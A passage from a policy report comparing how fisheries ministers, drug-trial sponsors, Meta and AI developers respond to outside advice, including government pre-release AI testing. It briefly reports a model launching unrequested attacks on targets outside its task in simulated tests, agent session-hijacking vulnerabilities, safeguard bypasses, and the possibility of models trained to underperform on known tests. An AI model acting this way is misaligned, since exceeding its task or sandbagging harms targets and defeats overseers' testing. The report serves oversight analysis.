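| 2026 | 174,357 | 299,010, by four parties | About 389,000 |
| 2027 | 352,938 | 352,938, by six parties | Shares not settled |

For 2026, ICES advised a 70% cut because it estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the lower limit of 3.07 million. The advised catch of 174,357 tonnes would give the stock an even chance of recovering above the limit in 2027. In November 2025, members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, opposed setting a total catch in line with the advice (Saving Seafood, 2025). The next month, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes instead.

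World Fishing reports a Scottish minister's figure of about 107.5% of the total allowable catch for the combined claims of all the coastal states. Subtracting the shares in the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* leaves roughly 28% for the EU and Greenland. Russia set its own quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

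| Country | Share of 299,010 tonnes | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| EU and Greenland (inferred) | 28.05% | 83,872 |
| Russia | 22.59% | 67,548 |
| Total | 130% | 388,984 |

The four countries' shares alone total about 237,600 tonnes, 36% more than ICES advised for everyone. The full sum is more than twice the advice. Actual catches may be lower, partly because NEAFC capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and the EU began enforcing the cap in its ports in July 2026.

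In December 2025, EU ministers initially followed the advice, setting a provisional limit at the advised level for the first half of 2026 (European Commission, *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities*, 2025). EU fishing companies complained that they were being penalised for other countries' overfishing (Baird Maritime, *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*). On 30 March 2026, the EU switched to the same 48% cut as the other four, citing the lack of a deal on anything stricter (Agence Europe, *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas*). If the EU alone had held back, it would have left more fish for its competitors. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it alone delays a release.

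Iceland's record supports the view that countries are less likely to follow scientific advice when they share a stock. O'Leary's team found that Iceland's politicians were much more likely than the EU's to follow the advice, but Iceland has joined the other countries that fish mackerel in claiming large shares of it. A plausible reason is that a country fishing a stock alone keeps the benefit of leaving fish in the sea. In Carpenter's data, too, quotas exceeded scientific advice by somewhat more for stocks in which non-EU countries held over a third of the total, at 24% compared with 19%.

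For 2027, ICES more than doubled its advised mackerel catch, to 352,938 tonnes, because the spawning stock was above the precautionary limit (Jonassen, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, 2026). *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026), from the Irish outlet NewsIreland.EU, described the same advice as an 11% cut. The cut is probably relative to the expected 2026 catch, which would then be about 397,000 tonnes, close to the sum in the table.

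In October 2026 the six coastal states accepted the advised total catch of Atlantic mackerel for 2027 but did not agree on how to share it, according to the Russian trade report *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* (Fishnews). NEAFC then adopted the same total by majority and allotted Russia 1,765 tonnes over Russia's objection (Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*). Judged by agreed totals alone, governments followed the advice for 2027, but they also did so for 2025, when catches were about 31% above the advised level.

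### The ministers' defence

Ministers and the fishing industry argue that the advice is uncertain and that ICES often revises it. The advice on mackerel is a good example. ICES itself described its 2026 advice as sensitive to the assumptions in its forecast. More than 40% of the spawning stock it projected for 2027 consisted of young fish whose numbers it had assumed from past years. In its *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026), the Pelagic Advisory Council complains that ICES's expert group had used 2014 to 2024 for this assumption, but the group drafting the advice replaced this with a shorter period starting in 2017.

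The revised advice for 2027 also gives the ministers some support. A year earlier, ICES had forecast that the spawning stock in 2026 would be below the limit even with no fishing. The stock is now above that limit, so either the earlier estimate was too low or ICES has changed the limit. In hindsight, the 2026 advice may well have been too strict.

Uncertainty in the stock estimates is a much weaker explanation for the pattern over decades. If ministers were only correcting for unreliable estimates, they would probably have set quotas below the advice about as often as above it, but they exceeded it about 70% of the time. Uncertainty about a depleted stock is also a reason for caution, because the estimate could be too high.

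The Faroese government similarly defended the 299,010-tonne catch by saying it follows ICES's own principle for sustainable fishing (WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*). The figure is one of ICES's catch scenarios, calculated by reducing the normal fishing rate in proportion to the stock's shortfall. But ICES did not advise it, because it gave a 57% chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027, compared with 50% for the advised catch. The difference in risk was modest, but the four governments still chose a plan that ICES expected to leave the stock below the limit.

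Mixed fisheries are a second problem, because a net can't catch one stock and leave another. For 2026 ICES advised no catch of North Sea horse mackerel, but boats in one area catch it together with western horse mackerel, for which ICES advised a limit of 74,214 tonnes. To follow the zero-catch advice strictly, those boats might have to stop fishing for the healthier stock there. Small by-catch quotas are a reasonable answer. This reasoning fits the Baltic cod decision fairly well, though the by-catch limits may not have needed to stay as high as they were.

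Mixed catches explain much less of the total excess over the advice. In Carpenter's data, five species that swim in large shoals (blue whiting, horse mackerel, mackerel, sprat and herring) account for about 76% of the tonnes above the advice. Boats usually target these shoals directly. Some mixing occurs, but it can't plausibly explain why blue whiting quotas exceeded the advice by 52% on average.

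The best-documented defence of departing from scientific advice is the cost to fishing communities of following it. BIM, Ireland's seafood development agency, estimated that the 2026 mackerel advice would cut the Irish quota from 39,914 tonnes to about 10,907, a loss of around €48 million. Ireland's industry for mackerel and similar fish directly supports more than 600 jobs. The Council of the EU acknowledges that it balances scientific advice against social and economic considerations. Weighing those costs is a legitimate task for elected ministers, and ICES does not do it for them.

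Higher quotas protect incomes only while the fish last. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the countries whose quotas most exceed scientific advice may be caught in a cycle in which overfishing delays the stock's recovery and leads scientists to advise further cuts. In that case, ministers are postponing the losses. They could instead follow the advice and pay fishing crews to stay in port while a stock recovers, but taxpayers would bear the cost immediately.

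## Outside advice to companies: trial monitoring committees and Meta's Oversight Board

When fisheries ministers exceed scientific advice, the extra income goes to their countries' fleets, but a company that ignores outside advice about its own product keeps the extra income itself. AI developers are in this position when outside testers advise them, as are companies in two older arrangements. Drug makers appoint committees to monitor clinical trials in progress. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post.

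### What a monitoring committee does

A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a small group of independent specialists that a trial's sponsor appoints to examine results as they come in. In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving the placebo. The committee sees unblinded results for each group, so it may learn long before the company does that patients on the drug are dying more often.

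Sponsors stay blinded because a company that knew the interim results could change the trial in response. For example, it could keep enrolling patients until a promising but inconclusive result became statistically significant, which raises the risk of a false positive. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* examined 586 trials that reported an interim analysis and found 28 in which researchers had used interim data or a committee's recommendations in a way that could have biased the trial.

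Some sponsors can see the data, however. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined the protocols and consent documents of 42 trials. The sponsor could review results during the study in eight trials and could not in 14. The documents for the other 20 were unclear on this.

The FDA issued guidance on data monitoring committees in 2006 and a draft revision in February 2024, partly because the committees were being used more, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). Under the draft, a committee's main job is to recommend to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial (King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024)). The sponsor then decides. The FDA's page for the draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*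 (2024), is labeled "Contains non-binding recommendations".

The protocol of a bowel cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, sets up a committee of a surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor. They examine the data after 80, 160 and 240 patients have completed treatment. Under the protocol, the trial stops at the first check if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group have had the complete operation, or if major complications are at least 20% higher than in the control group. After each check, the committee sends its advice to the steering committee, which runs the trial and makes the final decision. If the steering committee doesn't follow all of the advice, it must tell the ethics committee.

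### No known agreement rate

There appears to be no published count of how often sponsors follow their monitoring committees. Researchers have instead counted how many trials continued or stopped early. Of 586 trials with an interim analysis, 444 (76%) continued as planned. Another 75 stopped early because of benefit or harm to patients, 28 because they were unlikely to show an effect, and 26 for other reasons. These figures don't include what the committees advised, so they don't separate trials that continued against advice from trials that continued with their committee's support.

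*Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* offers less direct evidence. It found 682 children's trials that had halted early, most often because they had recruited too few patients. Among these, 15.7% of trials with a monitoring committee stopped because of the trial's own data, compared with 7.3% of those without one. The difference is consistent with committees' advice having an effect, but sponsors may also be more likely to appoint committees for riskier trials. Data for a better count are scarce. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* notes that previous studies suggested trial reports contain too little information about committees' work to assess their recommendations.

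A count would also need to separate permissive departures from restrictive ones. In a permissive departure, the sponsor continues a trial that the committee advised stopping, which could expose patients to harm. Trials continue by default, so the sponsor can do this by taking no action. In a restrictive departure, the sponsor stops a trial that the committee wanted to continue. Sponsors often reserve the right to do this. In 23 of the 42 protocols, the sponsor could end the trial for any reason, which would include a change in business plans.

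### AstraZeneca and its monitoring board

Disputes between companies and their trial monitoring committees rarely become public, because committees normally keep interim results confidential and a company that refused its committee's advice would have little reason to announce it. A dispute over AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine did become public in March 2021, but it was about how the company presented its results, not whether the trial should stop.

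On Monday 22 March, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective in its US trial. The figure came from an interim analysis with 32,449 participants and 141 symptomatic cases, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. Late that day, the trial's monitoring board told the company and two federal agencies it was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information that gave an incomplete picture of how well the vaccine worked. The agencies were the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority.

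NIAID made the concern public just after midnight, which WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called unusual. *The New York Times* also obtained a letter the board had sent to the company. According to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), the board told AstraZeneca that the company had deliberately misled the public and that the vaccine's efficacy was closer to 69–74%.

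AstraZeneca agreed the same day to give the board its most recent data, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. The company defended the original figure as the result of a planned interim analysis. Two days later, it published a fuller analysis of 190 cases that put efficacy at 76%.

The new figure was above the board's range and only three points below the company's first one, so the error mattered little medically. The board's objection was still sound. Planning an analysis in advance protects against choosing a favourable cut-off date afterwards, but a company announcing the result should still mention that newer data look worse.

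The board had no authority over a press release. Its warning worked quickly because the board also sent it to government agencies, and NIAID was willing to make it public. If the board had written only to AstraZeneca, the public would have had no reason to doubt the 79% figure until the company chose to update it.

### What makes it costly to ignore a committee

If a sponsor continues a trial against its monitoring committee's advice, the ethics committee can withdraw the approval that the trial requires, which gives the notification rule in the bowel cancer protocol some force. The investigators, the doctors who recruit and treat the patients, can refuse to continue. If a patient is later harmed, the monitoring committee's written warning would be damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

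The regulator probably matters most, because the sponsor needs its approval to sell the drug. Under the 2024 draft, committees should keep minutes, and the FDA can ask for them once the trial is complete, according to Hogan Lovells. Sponsors should also examine the reasons for a recommendation, since these may trigger a duty to report to the FDA. This could happen if a committee recommends changing the trial because it has found more serious, unexpected side effects among patients on the drug.

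A blinded sponsor also has little basis for rejecting advice to stop a trial because, unlike FDA officials who overrule an advisory committee, it hasn't seen the results. Following the advice can also save money, since a company gains nothing by completing a trial that is bound to fail.

Advice to stop a trial because it is forecast to fail can leave it unclear whether the drug works if the forecast is wrong. Biogen stopped its aducanumab trials early on such a forecast. If they had continued, they might have settled whether the drug worked.

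These pressures mainly discourage sponsors from continuing a trial that looks unsafe. They have much less effect on a company that wants to end a trial for business reasons, because stopping doesn't expose any more patients to the drug.

### Binding rulings and non-binding recommendations at Meta

Meta can apply Facebook's rules on speech without a regulator's approval, so the Oversight Board lacks the backing that the FDA gives a monitoring committee. Meta announced the Board in 2018, after years of criticism of how the company handled hate speech and political posts. The Board took its first cases in October 2020 and had 21 members in April 2025. It hears appeals from users who think Meta wrongly removed a post or wrongly left one up.

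Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money already committed if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to add more. In May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), and the Board did not disclose the amount.

The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta under a charter that the company accepted voluntarily. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta has committed to respond publicly to each one within 60 days. According to *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, the Board rates these responses on whether Meta has addressed every part of the recommendation, given a concrete timeline and committed to action. A response that does all three counts as comprehensive, and one that does two counts as somewhat comprehensive.

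The Board can issue a binding order and non-binding recommendations in the same case. In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos from Facebook, one of which showed a Scottish councillor appearing to make inflammatory remarks about refugees. Meta had left that video up after a user reported it. The Board also made nine recommendations that Meta may decline, such as showing high-risk AI content less prominently in users' feeds, according to PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026).

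In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its five-year review, the Board says Meta has kept its promises to honour the binding rulings and to respond to the non-binding recommendations. Meta's record of carrying out the recommendations is much weaker. Binding force may not explain the whole difference, even though the advisers and the company are the same, because the two kinds of decision also differ greatly in how hard they are to carry out. Removing one video takes Meta almost no effort, and anyone can check whether it is gone. Changing how an algorithm ranks posts for billions of people takes engineers' time, may reduce use of the platform, and is hard to verify from outside. Meta would probably comply more often with easy, visible requests even if none were binding.

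The Board's binding decisions also cover very few posts. Users and Meta submitted 558,235 appeals in 2024, and the Board issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. Any broad effect on Meta's platforms therefore has to come mainly from the Board's recommendations.

### Who counts the recommendations

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) classifies Meta's progress on the Board's recommendations as of 18 August 2025. The Board counts a recommendation as implemented only after Meta provides proof.

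| Status, according to the Board | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |
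| Total | 315 | 100% |

The Board reports that 74% of its 317 recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does", but the first four rows of the table add up to 77%. The two recommendations missing from the table may have been awaiting Meta's first response, which is another of the Board's categories, but that wouldn't explain the lower percentage.

Either figure gives a flattering impression. Published information shows that Meta fully implemented 19% of the recommendations, or 34% when partial implementation is included. The changes listed in the annual report imply that this combined share was about 29% a year earlier. In its five-year review, the Board said that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations, which can only be right if work in progress counts as finished.

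Meta reports an even higher figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That 80% can include changes that Meta explores and then decides against.

In Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025, "complete" means that Meta has stopped working on a recommendation, whether or not it passed the Board's test. The first six recommendations marked complete are ones Meta had agreed to implement only "in part". One of them asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. To pass the Board's test, Meta had to provide a full list of the former users and how long each had waited, and at least 75% of the waits had to be three weeks or less. Meta refused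 to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete.

The Board's classification is more trustworthy because the Board relies on evidence and publishes the categories separately. But the Board also has an interest in the result, since a high implementation rate supports its claim to be a model for other companies. An outside researcher could independently check a sample of the recommendations in the Board's public tracker.

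Some of the Oversight Board's non-binding recommendations have changed Meta's platforms. After a case about an altered video of President Biden, Meta began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024, and over 29 days that October users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook. The Board also persuaded Meta to relax a near-automatic ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", about people Meta classes as dangerous. The daily number of posts that used the word and got more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%, according to the Board's own data team. The team compared the months before and after the change without a control group, so news events could account for part of the rise.

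### The January 2025 rule change

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. It also loosened its rules on hateful content. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property". The company also said it would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that earlier measures had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, but Meta gave no data on error rates.

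Meta had not consulted the Board about the revised standard. Michael McConnell, one of the Board's co-chairs and a Stanford law professor, said, "This actually came as a surprise to us" (Fortune (2025)). The Daily Beast cites a single unnamed *New York Times* source who said that Meta executives had told officials of the incoming Trump administration about the change beforehand.

McConnell objected more to the timing than to the substance. He told NPR that he would have preferred the reforms in less partisan times, when people could judge them on their merits, and that the change looked like "buckling to political pressure". Meta can ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion before it changes a rule, but it is not obliged to.

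The Board responded in April 2025 with its first decisions since the change. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it criticised Meta for announcing the new rules "hastily" and for not sharing publicly any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It made 17 recommendations, some of them about the January changes, including that Meta carry out such an assessment and publish a report on it. The Board noted that the new rules had not affected its rulings on the posts in those cases. Those rulings were binding, but the Board could only advise Meta on the rules themselves, which would apply to millions of other posts.

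The Board's implementation rate leaves out decisions that Meta makes without seeking its advice. In January 2025, Meta made its largest rule change in years without asking the Board. Yet the same annual report, whose count ran to August 2025, showed a rise in the share of recommendations with published proof of full or partial implementation. The rate covers only questions that reached the Board, a limit that also applies to measures of how often the FDA follows its advisers as it holds fewer meetings.

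Meta later asked the Board for advice on part of the change, the expansion of Community Notes outside the United States. The Board accepted the request in November 2025, after Meta had already adopted the system at home. In April the Board had recommended that Meta continually compare Community Notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume, especially where false information could endanger public safety. At the end of the year, Meta's report still listed its commitment on that recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility".

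## Government testing of AI models before release

In the United States and Britain, government testing of AI models before release is voluntary. Officials measure what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, and the developer then decides whether to release it. The testing bodies don't appear to have published a recommendation for or against any release. Meta has promised to answer each of its Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, but AI developers have made no similar promise to these bodies.

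In 2026 the White House also began asking companies to hold back or restrict particular models. These requests are closer to advice on release than anything the testers have published, but the government has a good deal of other power over the companies.

### What CAISI tests

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then gave it its current name.

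CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests would hide its capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

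The developer gets information in return. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, and OpenAI described an example in a 2025 post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

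OpenAI responded quickly to these outside findings, but the fix cost the company little, and OpenAI chose to publicise it. Delaying a model's release would cost far more, and the example doesn't show whether OpenAI would do that if a finding called for it.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes evaluations done after release, so the number of models tested before release is smaller and unknown. NIST did not list the models or results, or explain why some models remained unreleased. A developer might have held a model back because of what CAISI found, or might not have finished it.

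### What the UK AI Security Institute tests

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and misuse risk, and developers routinely gave it access before release, also voluntarily. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación.

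The institute has no power to block a release. The government's 2023 policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the new body would not be a regulator and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe. Like CAISI, it reports weaknesses to developers. In its 2025 post, OpenAI credits the institute with more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

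Government testers can reasonably report their findings without judging whether a model is safe to release. Tests cover a limited set of dangers, and a model can behave differently once millions of people use it or the developer connects it to new tools. A government that declared a model safe would also share the blame if the model later caused harm. But FDA advisory committee members also have incomplete evidence when they vote.

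### Why there is no agreement rate

Government testing of AI models produces few recommendations on release and little public record of them, so it is hard to calculate how often decision-makers follow the advice.

| | FDA advisory committees | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on approval or release | Often, by vote | None published | None published |
| Public list of products reviewed | Yes | No, only a total | Partial |
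| Findings public before the decision | Yes | No | Usually after release |

Researchers therefore cannot compute an agreement rate for either body. Inferring advice from the findings is also difficult. A researcher could treat a report of weak safeguards as a recommendation to wait, but the testers may have thought that the developer could release the model and fix the safeguards later, or that the benefits outweighed the risk. The Medicare committee's confidence scores raise the same difficulty, although they are at least public.

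The share of reported vulnerabilities that a developer fixes before release would be easier to measure. It would resemble Meta's implementation rate for the Oversight Board's recommendations, and would have the same weakness if the developer did the counting. CAISI and UK AISI could produce a better figure because both know what they reported and can test the released version. They could publish it without describing the vulnerabilities.

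Even that rate would not show whether a developer would cancel or postpone a release on a tester's advice. Measuring that would require testers to state before the release whether they thought it should go ahead, and to publish their statement at some point.

### When the public sees the results

When the British and American institutes have published pre-release tests, they have usually done so after the model was out. Their joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model. Their report on OpenAI's o1 came out 13 days after that model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and UK AISI reported its tests on 28 September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out an unrequested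 attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs.

Developers can see findings earlier than the public, so tests may affect a product even if the findings are published late. But late publication means outsiders can't press a company to respond before it releases the model. The FDA, by contrast, has to post its briefing documents before a committee meets. Testers have some good reasons to wait, since an early report could reveal an unannounced product or show attackers a weakness the developer hasn't fixed. A short summary on the day of release would avoid most of these problems.

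CAISI then stopped publishing altogether. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told it to pause public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported directive and called for CAISI to resume publishing (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The directive is known only through the press, but the halt in publishing is easier to confirm. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

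CAISI had also lost two directors by then. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders could not tell whether anyone had changed a finding.

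### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on AI models concerns their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are "covered frontier models".
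2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, so the general public may get the model later. The order does not provide for the government to recommend for or against release at any stage. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. CAISI has only a small role, although it had more experience of testing unreleased models than most of the government. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, as one of several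 bodies.

The procedure also covers only the danger from hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had modest hacking ability would presumably fall below the threshold, and only the separate CAISI agreements would apply.

Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and on 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would begin using it. A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and there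 is no sign that the government has published it since.

Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers could train a model to do badly on questions they knew, and the questions might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the list of participating companies, the number of models tested or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without that information, researchers can't even count how many developers used the voluntary procedure and how many skipped it.

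The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch errors. It proposes an advisory review in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models and cleared federal agencies would keep the final say. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

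Lawyers and journalists disagree about how voluntary the procedure is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but notes that it creates a government-managed review window before release. The Next Web describes it as "a de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. That goes beyond the order's text, which lets a developer stay out. But a developer's freedom to stay out depends on what officials might do in response, which OpenAI had to consider three weeks after the order.

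### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. During this preview, he said, the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, which were concerned about how a capable model could be misused. OpenAI complied, and it released the model to the public on 9 July.

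The government recommended a restriction and the company accepted it, although it could have refused. But several features of the case make it a poor guide to how developers treat advice.

The government had just shown that it could restrict access to AI models as well as make requests. Earlier in June, it had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls this a "chaotic federal ban". *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House had also opposed Anthropic's plan that spring to give another 70 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing only under its own section on AI models, and it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. OpenAI's managers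 could reasonably wonder what the government would do if they refused.

An FDA advisory committee cannot punish the FDA for ignoring its advice. With GPT-5.6, the government was the adviser and had more power than the company making the decision, so a request like this is better described as informal regulation than as advice. It lacks the protections that usually come with regulation, such as published criteria, written reasons and a route of appeal. A company that objects risks antagonizing the White House.

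OpenAI may still have agreed for its own reasons. Before any known government request, Anthropic had chosen to release Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations first, so a gradual release was already an accepted way to launch a model with strong hacking skills. A delay of about two weeks also harms a company much less than cancelling a product. If OpenAI had already been planning a short preview, the request might have changed only who approved the customers. Altman's message doesn't make this clear, and neither the government nor OpenAI has published the exchange.

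It is also unclear whether any test prompted the request, which came from policy offices. Nobody has published a CAISI or NSA evaluation that explains it. If officials relied on test results, testing influenced, through the White House, a model's release, but the testers' own view of what should happen remains unknown.

### Models withheld from UK testers

Developers also choose which governments may test their models. In September 2026, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. He added that it still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra.

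On 24 September *Politico* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official said the reason for the request was that "they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. That appears to conflict with UK AISI's early access to Astra, unless US officials had already finished testing it.

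A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government played down the effect and said UK AISI was still working closely with both companies and the US government.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic also declined to comment on *Politico*'s report, but when it launched Mythos 5.1 it had said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic had also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Anthropic therefore appears to have done what the government wanted. It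 isn't clear whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

The request meant that one government's testers were asking the companies for access while another government was asking them to refuse it, a conflict FDA sponsors don't face. UK AISI had relied on the companies' goodwill since 2023 and had no legal right to access. It could still have examined the public versions of the new models, but presumably only after release and with their safeguards on.

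The US government reversed its policy within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relays the *Telegraph*'s report that developers could again give the institute early access to their models without opposition from the administration. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change in a speech on 12 October. Asked how long it would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

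This episode matters for measuring how far testing influences release because testing is voluntary. UK AISI sees only the models that developers choose to send and that the US government doesn't object to. If companies withheld the models most likely to alarm the testers, the institute's published record would make AI seem safer than it is. De Zoete's letter suggests that this had not generally happened, since he wrote that the institute was testing models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". But he was defending the institute to a committee that was asking about a model the institute had missed.

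### The European Commission's power over the market

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. The Act applies to general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, with extra duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". These developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

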